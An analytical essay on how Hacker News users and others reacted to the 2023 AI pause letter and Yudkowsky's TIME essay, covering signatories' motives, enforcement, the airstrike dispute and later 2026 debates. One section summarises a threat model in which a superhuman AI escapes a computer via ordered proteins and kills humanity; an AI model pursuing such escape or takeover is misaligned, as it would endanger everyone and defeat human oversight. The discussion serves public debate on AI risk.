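# How Hacker News reacted to the 2023 AI pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME essay

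## The letter, the essay and the Hacker News threads

In March 2023 two public appeals called for a halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, asked AI laboratories to stop such training for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years trying to get the industry to take the dangers of AI seriously, thought the pause letter asked for far too little. He responded on 29 March with an essay in TIME, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Users argued about both on Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site run by the startup investor Y Combinator and popular with programmers and startup founders.

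OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 in the middle of that month. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text. Making one takes a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Their owners house them in data centres in groups called clusters. Both appeals targeted training runs because a company that cannot finish one has no new model to release.

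### The pause letter

The letter's central request was for all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

The institute wanted the pause to last at least six months. During that time, labs and independent experts would together write safety protocols, which outside experts would audit, and any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Labs could still work on systems less powerful than GPT-4 and improve the models they had, and the institute wanted them to focus on making those models more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. It also asked governments for regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of large pools of computing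 power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

The letter's threshold was its weak point. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a Fortune report, that the letter did not define a model's "power" or include a method of verifying a pause. Two days later, the institute suggested in an FAQ that the amount of computation in a training run could serve as a measure of power. This was a sensible fix, because nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but an inspector could in principle count chips and the hours they run. However, the FAQ came out after the first wave of readers had formed a view.

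The letter asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace humanity, and risk losing control of civilisation. Its first footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of existing large language models. Someone worried about spam and someone worried about extinction could both sign the letter. One signatory, on a blog page titled *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), acknowledged that other people may have signed for other reasons. The range of harms also makes hostile comments harder to interpret, because a user who scoffed at "the letter" might have had only one of them in mind.

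The institute argued that a halt was feasible because society had already paused human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous). None of these had nearly as much commercial money behind it as AI had in 2023, so they are weak guides to whether companies would comply. The institute had a stronger argument in OpenAI's own recent statement that at some point labs might need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power they used. The institute wrote in the letter that this point had come.

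The letter gathered signatures quickly. Kahn counted more than 1,100 on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The blogging signatory put the number at 30,000 on 5 May, and the Future of Life Institute now displays 31,810. The early figures may be unreliable because the form at first accepted names without checking them. The list briefly included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi wrote that worries about fake signatures led to a pause while the organisers dealt with them, and thought that the letter might have come out slightly earlier than planned. An early release may also explain why the institute dates the letter 22 March, while Yudkowsky, writing on the 29th, described it as published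 that day.

### Yudkowsky's essay

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who signed it. He took issue with its phrase "human-competitive intelligence" because he was more concerned about what happens once AI is smarter than people than about machines matching people at their jobs. He thought a lab might cross that critical line without noticing.

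Yudkowsky thought the expected outcome of building such a system under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". His reasoning was roughly as follows. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and an AI that doesn't care about them could kill them without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. Humanity would lose a conflict with it as surely as the eleventh century would lose a war against the twenty-first. Keeping it inside a computer would not help for long, since laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences, and a clever enough system could use them to get a foothold in the physical world. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to try again.

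The field had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. By that estimate, a six-month pause would provide about a sixtieth of the time needed. He also saw no plan for using the time. OpenAI's declared intention was to have some future AI do the safety research, and in his view DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all.

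Most of these steps are assertions with an analogy attached. Yudkowsky had argued for them at length elsewhere, but a reader who met them for the first time in a magazine had little to go on besides his confidence. The proposal that followed was much more concrete:

- **An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs**, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He toyed with one for systems trained only on biology, and said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.
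- **The closure of all large GPU clusters.**
- **A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system**, which would fall over the years. The reason for lowering it is that training methods improve. The same number of chips yields a more capable model each year, so a fixed ceiling would let capability creep upwards.
- **Immediate multinational agreements**, so that the banned work could not simply move abroad.
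- **A record of every GPU sold.**
- **Force as a last resort.** If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium.

He went further, writing that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. On 31 March, as the dispute over airstrikes grew, he explained in a note that he meant the risk of retaliation, not a nuclear first strike. He added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the policy, but was describing what he thought survival would take.

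The institute asked companies to act first and governments to step in if they didn't, while Yudkowsky wanted states to act from the start and be ready to use force. A reader could find the pause reasonable and the essay deranged without contradiction. A reader could also accept Yudkowsky's premises and conclude that the pause was a waste of effort, which is close to his own position, though he did call it an improvement on the margin.

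### How Hacker News works

Anyone with an account can submit a link to Hacker News. Other users can upvote it, which raises its score in points, and comment on its page, called a thread. According to the Hacker News FAQ, users can downvote comments but not submissions, and only once their karma (roughly, the upvotes on everything they have posted minus the downvotes) has passed a threshold. Downvoted comments fade to a paler grey. Users can also flag a post, and with enough flags it goes "dead" and disappears from the default view.

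A submission's place on the front page depends on its points and its age. The basic rule divides the points, *P*, by a power of the time *t* since submission:

rank score = *P* / *t*^*g*

*How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), an outside analysis of the site, calls the exponent *g* gravity. If *g* were 2, a link with 200 points after ten hours would tie with one that had 50 points after five. Stories therefore sink as they age unless they keep getting votes. Flags, moderators, anti-abuse software and a program that demotes "overheated discussions" also move submissions up or down. Points make a link more visible, and visibility brings more points, so a link that slips off the front page loses readers who might have voted for it.

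Y Combinator owns and funds Hacker News. Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI when the two appeals came out, had been Y Combinator's president from 2014 to 2019. The connection is relevant because the letter asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and some critics thought certain signatories wanted time to catch up with the company. It is not evidence that anybody tilted the discussion. According to the site's FAQ, its staff are editorially independent and moderate less, not more, when Y Combinator or one of its startups is the topic, but outsiders can't easily check this.

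### The threads and their figures

In May or early June 2025, a user submitted Yudkowsky's essay again, and another user, gnabgib, replied with links to two earlier threads and their totals. The exchange appears on frontpage, an independent site that copies Hacker News.

| Thread on the TIME essay | Points | Comments | Comments per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 35364833 (2023) | 219 | 404 | 1.8 |
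| Item 35504887 (2023) | 36 | 79 | 2.2 |
| Repost (2025) | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |

All three threads are about the essay. gnabgib had no reason to list discussions of the pause letter, so these totals don't show how much attention the letter drew. There were certainly other submissions on the subject. *On Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time op-ed* (theteams.kr, 2023) appears in a list of titles that seems to come from Hacker News, judging by its "Show HN" and "Ask HN" labels. The list, which has no scores, also includes an item dated 30 March that describes the six-month moratorium as terrible, in nearly the same words as a tweet by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that Kahn had quoted the day before.

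Users could upvote the essay without agreeing with it, so its 219 points are not a count of people in favour. The site's guidance is to vote for what one finds intellectually interesting, which can include alarming proposals. A user who thought the essay was dangerous nonsense might have upvoted it so that others would come and say so. Users who disliked it and moved on did not affect the score.

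The ratio of comments to points is no better as a measure of opinion. Each user can upvote a submission once but can comment many times, so two people who trade ten replies add ten comments and perhaps no points. The 404 comments could have come from 300 people or from 80. A high ratio does suggest that people were more interested in commenting than in upvoting, but a quarrel, a long technical digression or a string of jokes could all produce one. The ratios of 2.2 and 1.8 also don't show that the smaller thread was angrier, because it had only 36 points and eight more upvotes would have erased the difference. That thread may also have been smaller because moderators bury reposts of a story that has had significant attention within the past year or so.

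The comments are better evidence than the totals, but they have limits. Threads close after two weeks, so the first and largest discussion of the essay records first reactions from late March to mid-April 2023, while the handful of people who commented in 2025 had seen two more years of AI development. Voting and flagging affect what later visitors see, and users with enough karma have more influence over this than newcomers. People who feel strongly, enjoy arguing or happen to be online comment more than people who are indifferent, and the great majority only read. Totals from one English-language site with a strong startup focus can't represent the opinion of software developers in general, let alone the public.

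A comment is evidence that somebody made a particular argument at a certain place and time, and readers can test that argument on its merits. They can seldom tell who made it, because many users post under a pseudonym, and a username alone rarely reveals whether its owner trains models for a living, has invested in a company that does, or has never worked with one.

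## Suspicion of the signatories' motives

Soon after TIME published Yudkowsky's essay, a commenter on a forum he had founded wrote that many people on Hacker News seemed suspicious of the pause letter because on the surface it looked like "the losers in a race trying to gain a local political advantage". The commenter planned to sign the letter anyway, and liked the essay partly because it made clearer that commercial rivalry was not the point.

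The commenter based "many" on an impression and quoted nobody. But the commenter was about to sign the letter and had little reason to exaggerate its bad reception, so the suspicion was probably common enough for a casual reader of the site to notice.

### The catch-up charge

Critics argued that some signatories had signed for money. Most observers took GPT-4 to be the most powerful model in existence, so a pause on training anything stronger would stop OpenAI from training a successor while anyone with a weaker model could keep improving it. Some signatories owned or worked for companies with weaker models, and on this argument, six months to catch up with OpenAI would be worth a lot of money to them.

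Diomidis Spinellis, a professor of software engineering, made a fuller version of the case on his website on 30 March, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (2023). He accepted that the letter identified real risks, including misinformation and loss of control, but objected that the proposed pause "photographs OpenAI's offering" and gives other companies, many of them employers of the signatories, time to match it. He argued that people who truly wanted to reduce the risks would have set a much lower threshold for the pause, so that it also covered the companies that needed to catch up. He thought they would also have asked for a longer pause, since no democracy could pass the regulations they wanted in six months.

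The point about the threshold is better than a bare accusation because it gives readers something to check. However, the institute's choice also has an innocent explanation. GPT-4 was already in public use, so another model of the same strength would mostly add a competitor, whereas nobody knew what a stronger model could do. Someone worried about unknown abilities would set the threshold at GPT-4's level, but so would someone who wanted to hold OpenAI back, so the threshold is weak evidence for either motive.

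Spinellis may well be right that six months was too short for legislation, but it was also rather short for overtaking OpenAI. This counts against the charge that signatories wanted the pause so they could catch up, since a signatory with that motive should have wanted a longer one.

He also found it insulting that the institute was worrying about "fulfilling" jobs now, after automation had already put factory workers, booksellers and travel agents out of work. He thought the worry somewhat hypocritical coming from privileged knowledge workers, who would once have dismissed it as Luddism. This accusation of professional self-interest fits more of the signatories than the catch-up charge does, since far more of them made their living from knowledge work than from selling language models.

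Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported that the linguist Emily Bender, whose own paper the letter cites, accused its authors of "unhinged A.I. hype" that helped AI companies sell their products. She and the German technology critic Jürgen Geuter also distrusted the institute because of its association with longtermism, an ethical view that gives great weight to humanity's distant future. Bender's charge that the letter was free advertising for companies like OpenAI is hard to reconcile with Spinellis's charge that it was a way of holding OpenAI back.

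### Who stood to gain

Elon Musk is the critics' best example. The day after the letter appeared, Mathews (2023) noted in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* that Musk had co-founded OpenAI and was its biggest initial donor. By then he was also preparing a competitor. On 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, he had incorporated in Nevada the company that became xAI, which he announced in July. In 2015 he had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter. Kahn also named Emad Mostaque, an early signatory and the founder and chief executive of Stability AI, a company best known for its image generator.

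A pause on the institute's terms would have done these two men little harm. thezvi estimated that at most four organisations could train anything more powerful than GPT-4 within the next six months. A new company like Musk's was surely not one of them, and Stability AI probably wasn't either. Both could have carried on while OpenAI waited. The critics were therefore right that some prominent signatories had a commercial interest in the pause.

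Commercial rivalry seems a weaker explanation for the list as a whole. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) picked out Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT, none of whom was known for selling a rival to GPT-4. Academics have interests too. thezvi mentioned a quip by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the six months were for getting papers ready for AI conferences, but found it "far too cynical even for me", and that motive would in any case be very different from wanting to take OpenAI's customers.

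Victoria Krakovna is harder to classify, and her case shows why a signatory's employer is weak evidence of motive. She worked at DeepMind, so a critic reading the list of employers would count her as a competitor's employee. But she also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is a more obvious reason for her to sign, and DeepMind's owner, Google, was one of the few companies the pause would have restricted.

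Stronger evidence about motives comes from OpenAI's actual rivals, two of which did not support a pause. Google had fallen behind in chatbots and had a good deal to gain if OpenAI stood still, yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not take up the idea. He called the matter a collective action problem and supposed that the organisers had meant to start a conversation, according to Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*. Aidan Gomez, who ran the language-model startup Cohere, said that a pause was "not plausibly implementable". Both companies may have feared that regulation would follow, or doubted that OpenAI would comply, so their response doesn't clear the people who did sign. But it doesn't fit well with the idea that the industry was uniting against OpenAI.

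Most of the signatories had not written the letter. In *Why They're Worried*, a study of early signatories, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) describe them as "unconsulted" and say that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication. Mostaque's interest in the pause could explain why he signed, but it could explain the GPT-4 threshold only if he or someone with a similar interest had influenced the drafting. Musk's donation makes the suspicion more reasonable in his case, though a gift made eight years earlier is weak evidence that he chose the wording.

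Some of the first published signatures were fake, which was also a problem for users who judged the letter by its signatories. Yann LeCun's was especially misleading because his employer, Meta, was developing its own language models, and a suspicious reader could have taken him for another competitor. The institute later announced that it had directly verified the names near the top of the list. Struckman and Kupiec put the total at over 50,000 within two months, far more than the institute displays now, and unverified names may account for some of the difference. These doubts don't apply to Musk, who has spoken publicly about signing.

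### What six months would have done to OpenAI's lead

thezvi argued that a pause would hardly have helped OpenAI's rivals, which, if true, greatly weakens the charge against the signatories, whatever they hoped for. During the pause, OpenAI could keep collecting data from its users, fine-tuning GPT-4 (adjusting the finished model with further, smaller rounds of training), and building plug-ins and other products on it. It could also use the idle computing power for GPT-4. When it trained a successor, six months late, it would have nearly six months' worth of better methods to use. thezvi concluded that a lead which a six-month pause could seriously damage "wasn't worth much".

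This argument is persuasive about technique but less so about the market. A rival that reached GPT-4's level during the pause could offer customers an equivalent product, and OpenAI would have nothing stronger to offer until it had trained and tested a new model. A few months of near-parity might matter a great deal to a company still looking for its first large customers. thezvi also doubted that OpenAI was ahead in the ways that would matter in the long run, and conceded that a longer pause would need separate thought.

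One version of the catch-up worry accuses nobody of bad motives, and thezvi counted it among the reasonable objections. If the leading lab is well ahead and willing to slow down when its systems become dangerous, its lead gives it time to be careful. A pause that lets the others catch up uses up that time early and leaves several labs level, with none able to slow down safely. The argument depends on the leader voluntarily giving up some of its advantage at the right moment, and in 2023 nobody outside OpenAI had much reason to count on that. Supporters of the pause would still have to answer this objection, whatever the signatories' motives.

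Yudkowsky's proposal would have stopped every company, so it wouldn't have helped any of them catch up, but his sincerity doesn't show that the letter's signatories were sincere. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, did sign. According to thezvi, Soares thought the letter was a step in the right direction but agreed more with the TIME essay. So at least one signatory wanted the race to end without giving any company an advantage.

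### What the signatories gave as their reasons

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked early signatories about their motives for a course paper. They emailed the first hundred with public email addresses, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, since a message from an MIT address was more likely to get through to them. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 from in-person conversations and the rest from written answers.

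Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former executive at the software company Red Hat, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory admitted not reading all of it. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears.

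The signatories mostly wanted to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, which a firm in a fierce race might otherwise find hard to justify to its investors. Others wanted the public to take notice. Several worried that a few companies were gathering too much power, which an unsympathetic reader could mistake for a competitor's grudge against OpenAI. Perilli, who had his own business, said he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but wanted outsiders to be able to inspect its data and training methods.

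These answers are limited evidence against the charge that the signatories generally wanted time to catch up with OpenAI. Struckman and Kupiec warn of an "exceptionally small sample size" and "unabashed sampling bias". The people they name are mostly academics, who had the least to gain from a pause at OpenAI, so the study offers little evidence about the heads of AI companies. The interviewees also read and approved how the paper presented them, and a signatory who had hoped to profit from the pause would have been unlikely to tell two students so. Some interviewees admitted that they had not read the letter or did not agree with it, which makes them more believable in general, but a profit motive would have been harder to admit.

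At the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June 2023, Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and explained that he had wanted to put his view on record. Mollman reported that he also repeated his call for strong regulation. If Musk was telling the truth, he can't have been counting on six months to build a rival to OpenAI. But he made the remark after the pause had failed to happen, and signing hadn't required him to give anything up. Someone who expected the letter to be ignored could sign it and keep hiring engineers. The remark is about as consistent with sincere pessimism as with a wish to look responsible.

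Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop companies from working on models more powerful than GPT-4. He blamed a "race to the bottom" among them. The people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had similarly low expectations, which suggests that most of those involved saw the letter as a public warning. A warning can still serve a commercial purpose, but a plan to gain six months makes sense only if the people behind it think a pause is possible.

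### Interest and argument

Any interest a signatory had in the pause does not affect how well the institute argued for it. Musk's plans for xAI, for example, have no bearing on whether engineers in 2023 understood how GPT-4 produced its answers, which anyone could investigate without knowing who had signed. A user who dismissed the letter because Musk had signed it had a reason to distrust him but still needed to answer the letter's argument.

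By publishing the signatories' names with the letter, the institute invited readers to think that people who knew the field were alarmed. Most readers couldn't judge the technical claims themselves, and if they relied on the signatories instead, they were entitled to ask what those people stood to gain. On that basis, a reader in 2023 had good reason to discount Musk's and Mostaque's signatures, but much less reason to discount Bengio's or Russell's.

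The same rule applies to critics of the pause. One critic Meyer quoted, Tim Hwang, headed FiscalNote, which had just begun letting ChatGPT draw on its data. He had a stake in ChatGPT's progress, but he may still have been right that companies would not give up so much money.

Anthropic, one of the leading AI labs, later slowed its own work, which bears on the charge. In November 2026 it put off its next large training run by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), thezvi reports that 1,224 employees of leading labs signed the letter that year and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

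Anthropic's delay gave its competitors time, to its own disadvantage, whereas critics accused the 2023 signatories of wanting to hold competitors back. The delay is therefore a counterexample to the idea that anyone in the AI business who favours slowing down must have that motive. But it is poor evidence about Musk or Mostaque, because they had called for a pause that would mainly affect other people's companies, and Anthropic was acting more than three years later, with far more capable systems. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, since a reputation for caution can help win over customers and regulators.

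## Ridicule, practical objections and agreement

A Hacker News user could believe that every signatory was honest and still think the pause was a bad idea. When somebody submitted Yudkowsky's essay again around May 2025, five users gave opinions on it. One made a joke about Yudkowsky, two thought it was too late to stop AI, one wanted AI gone for good, and one found the essay too mild. Five users are too few to show how common each view was, but they raised several arguments that others have made at much greater length.

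### The "hype man" joke

constantcrying wrote, "Yudkowsky has to be the best hype man for AI." The serious point behind the joke is that anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone is also telling investors and customers that it is extraordinarily powerful. Emily Bender had made a similar complaint about the pause letter in 2023.

The commenter constantcrying may be right that the warning promoted AI. It's less likely that Yudkowsky wanted this, since he was asking governments to close the data centres that AI companies depend on, but constantcrying didn't accuse him of doing it on purpose.

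The joke doesn't address whether the warning is correct, since a storm forecast can sell generators whether or not the storm arrives. If "hype" means exaggeration, though, AI should have turned out much weaker than the warnings implied, and so far it hasn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described "a summer of extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Those leaps don't show that AI will kill everyone, but they make it harder to dismiss talk of its power as salesmanship.

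### Whether it was too late

In the same 2025 thread, sherdil2022 wrote that "the genie is out of the bottle", and az09mugen replied that Pandora's box was open. Neither elaborated. They could have meant that people can't unlearn how to build AI, or that somebody will keep building it regardless of what everyone else agrees to.

Both 2023 appeals were about future training runs, which take chips, electricity and money as well as knowledge. Neither depended on people unlearning the methods, which would be impossible. In a Hacker News thread of July 2026, a user arguing against restrictions on AI cited a useful precedent, the Nth Country Experiment. In this 1960s US project, three young physicists with no weapons experience set out to design a nuclear bomb and succeeded after more than two years. According to the user, nonproliferation efforts then shifted from guarding knowledge to controlling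 materials. For AI, the equivalent material would be specialised chips.

The image of a genie let out of its bottle fits existing models better than future ones. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training), anyone can copy them, and no later agreement could recover every copy. A shutdown in 2023 would have left those models in circulation, but it could still have prevented stronger ones.

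Other users worried about rivals. One wrote in July 2026 that slowing down was a bad idea because "China will not slow it down for you", and another replied that the point was to start international coordination. Yudkowsky had anticipated this objection in his essay. He wanted the United States to show China that it was trying to prevent a technology that would kill people in both countries, not seeking an advantage. That might reassure a Chinese government that distrusts American motives, but it wouldn't persuade one that thinks the danger is small. The pause letter had the same problem, because a US moratorium would not bind a Chinese lab.

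In February 2026, a Hacker News user called goodmythical made a more technical version of the "too late" argument, that AI doesn't need big data centres. The user argued that closing them would only push researchers towards more efficient models, and that an AI could be spread across many small machines. The user's example was Folding@Home, a project that borrows volunteers' computers for biological research. At its peak it reached 2.4 exaFLOPS, or 2.4 billion billion calculations a second.

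Another user, ben_w, answered with some arithmetic. One of Nvidia's AI servers draws 14.3 kilowatts and performs 72 to 144 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS), which comes to roughly 5 to 10 petaFLOPS per kilowatt. If half the power of a one-gigawatt data centre goes to computing, then:

500,000 kW × 5 to 10 petaFLOPS per kW = 2,500 to 5,000 exaFLOPS

That is one or two thousand times Folding@Home's peak. The comparison somewhat overstates the data centre's advantage, because AI servers reach those speeds with low-precision numbers that are too coarse for much scientific work. But the chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, which slow home internet connections would hinder. ben_w therefore had the better case about the largest training runs. goodmythical's point about efficiency is harder to answer, and only Yudkowsky's proposal to lower the ceiling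 on computing power over time made any allowance for it.

### Policing computation

Many opponents of a moratorium worry less that enforcement would fail than about what successful enforcement would require. Vivek Haldar sets out this objection in full in *AI doomers will doom us*, the script of a video he made outside Hacker News. He starts with inspectors who can look inside every data centre and with tamper-proof GPUs that report forbidden work. Because developers could also train AI on ordinary processors, he argues, the authorities would have to police all computing and eliminate encryption. They would then need to watch every chip factory, and monitor electricity use and much of the rest of industry to find secret factories. He expects that such a body, once it existed, would look for other technologies to ban. He complains that nobody raised individual liberty in Yudkowsky's podcast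 interviews.

Haldar assumes that the authorities must catch every training run, however small. A ban on only the largest runs would need much less surveillance, because a run on thousands of chips takes a large building, a lot of power and a purchase from one of a few suppliers. A user in the July 2026 thread argued that the supply of GPUs was so constrained that checking compliance was "a surprisingly tractable problem at least for now". Another asked how an outsider could tell training from inference, the everyday running of a finished model, when the same chips do both. Somebody suggested randomly sampling what the chips were doing. That could work, but data centres also hold their customers' private business, so some of Haldar's worry would remain.

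It would also grow with time. If, to use invented figures, a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, about 310 chips would be enough after five years and about ten after ten years. Inspectors who began with a few dozen sites would eventually have to visit university departments and small businesses. Haldar's warning of a police state is therefore a fairer objection to Yudkowsky's indefinite moratorium than to a six-month pause.

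Haldar would prefer scientists to regulate themselves, as he thinks biologists did at the Asilomar conference in 1975. They had worried that splicing DNA might create a dangerous virus or bacterium, and they agreed on precautions, by his account without involving government. But the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year. Researchers had also halted some of these experiments before the conference, so Asilomar looks rather like what the pause letter proposed, with researchers stopping, agreeing on rules and starting again. It is weaker evidence that AI companies would do the same, because the biologists were mostly academics and had no product to get to market before a competitor.

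### The airstrike dispute

Soon after the essay appeared, Yudkowsky's willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike provoked a long argument on the forum he had founded. One defender wrote that the passage was "not in any way a call for violence", arguing that Yudkowsky was describing ordinary treaty enforcement and that war is less likely when the terms are clear and everybody expects others to enforce them. A critic answered that it was "absolutely a call for violence" and pointed to the essay's phrase "country outside the agreement". Such a country hasn't signed the treaty, so bombing it wouldn't be enforcing the treaty against a violator.

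Another defender conceded that the passage was, strictly speaking, a conditional call for violence, but said it was no more so than a treaty banning chemical weapons. Critics thought the precedents were poor. One argued that states had rarely used force over breaches of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, that it was legally doubtful when they did, and that nobody had seriously proposed risking a nuclear exchange to prevent one. Another compared the passage to calls for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which people had also justified as pre-emptive self-defence. The defenders persuaded at least one person to withdraw an earlier accusation that Yudkowsky was advocating violence.

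Yudkowsky plainly meant the threat to cover countries that had not signed, as the critics said. But the defenders were right that he was proposing a policy for governments to announce in advance, and was not encouraging individuals to attack anything. People who objected to "violence" without saying whether they meant force by governments or attacks by individuals often ended up arguing about different things.

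Haldar objects that Yudkowsky would actually doom humanity to prevent a theoretical doom. He blames longtermism, particularly Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10^58 minds could exist in the future, a number so large that a billion deaths today would hardly matter in comparison. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on those future minds, because he expected everyone now alive to die. Anyone who agreed with him would prefer even a terrible war that left survivors.

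The main disagreement is over how likely that outcome is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's forum put the risk of ruin at about 1% and thought his proposals would be "deranged" at that level, but might be justified at 50% or more. Someone replied that 1% of 8 billion people is still 80 million. That is a good reason to take a 1% risk seriously, but it isn't enough to justify airstrikes, which have risks of their own. If the policy raised the chance of a nuclear war that would kill 2 billion people by four percentage points, it would also kill 80 million people on average, and it would only break even if it removed the risk from AI completely. With a 50% risk from AI, the expected toll is 4 billion, and the same policy looks well worth the risk. Most people who mocked the passage probably thought the risk from AI was far closer to 1%, or lower.

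### Agreement and the prisoner's dilemma

In the 2025 thread, vouaobrasil quoted the pause letter's request for a six-month pause and replied that AI needed to be shut down for "more than that, forever". The user wrote that a prisoner's dilemma would otherwise lead people to create a technology too powerful for them to handle. This goes further than Yudkowsky, who wanted an indefinite halt because nobody yet knew how to make superhuman AI safe.

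In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two labs, A and B, can each pause or race. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. So A races either way, and B does too for the same reasons. Each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had paused. Goodwill alone won't fix this, because a lab that pauses by itself gets the worst result in the table.

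A binding ban changes the payoffs. If inspectors catch a racing lab with probability *p* and the penalty is *F*, the expected penalty for racing is *pF*. In this table a lab gains 1 by racing, whatever the other lab does, so pausing becomes the better choice when *pF* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheats. Someone who thinks they could do that has a good argument for a ban, but someone who thinks that cheats would nearly always escape, or that no government would impose the penalty, would consider a pause futile. vouaobrasil and the users who talked about genies may therefore have agreed about the race and disagreed only about enforcement.

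AI companies describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, Axios reported a growing consensus among them that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

The table assumes that a lab which races alone comes out ahead. Yudkowsky denied this, because he thought superhuman AI would kill its makers along with everyone else. If both labs believed him, the 4s would become disasters, and neither would have any reason to race while the other paused. The dilemma arises because at least one lab thinks it can win and survive. Persuading people of the danger could therefore reduce the need for enforcement. A user in July 2026 similarly suggested that American and Chinese leaders would make a deal once AI had scared them enough.

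titanomachian, another user in the 2025 thread, thought that Yudkowsky was "not radical enough". The user compared his plan to closing Chinese factories for a couple of days so that Beijing has blue skies for a parade, and asked why people already living with nuclear weapons, neo-fascism and natural disasters should care about one more danger. The comparison suits the six-month pause better than Yudkowsky's indefinite shutdown. titanomachian said that a plan in the style of *Terminator 2*, a film whose heroes blow up the laboratory developing a dangerous AI, would have their support. It is hard to tell how serious this was. Taken literally, it endorses private sabotage, whereas Yudkowsky's essay left the use of force to governments.

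### The thread of July 2026

Hacker News users returned to these arguments in late July 2026, when the lab employees' open letter on pacing the frontier came out. The letter asked for less than either of the 2023 appeals. According to Fortune (2026), it asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Because the request was so different, comparing these comments with the earlier ones can't show whether users had changed their minds.

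One user called the discussion "incredibly discouraging" and complained of lazy dismissals. Users repeated several old objections, writing that the genie was out of the bottle, that China would not slow down, and that enforcement would create a "global panopticon surveillance state". One asked whether supporters were prepared to bomb data centres. Another thought the warnings were really compliments to the technology, the same idea as in the "hype man" joke.

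Users also questioned motives again, but this time they accused the leading companies, rather than those that had fallen behind, of trying to shut out cheaper open-weight models before going public. One sceptic noted that employees of several smaller firms had also signed.

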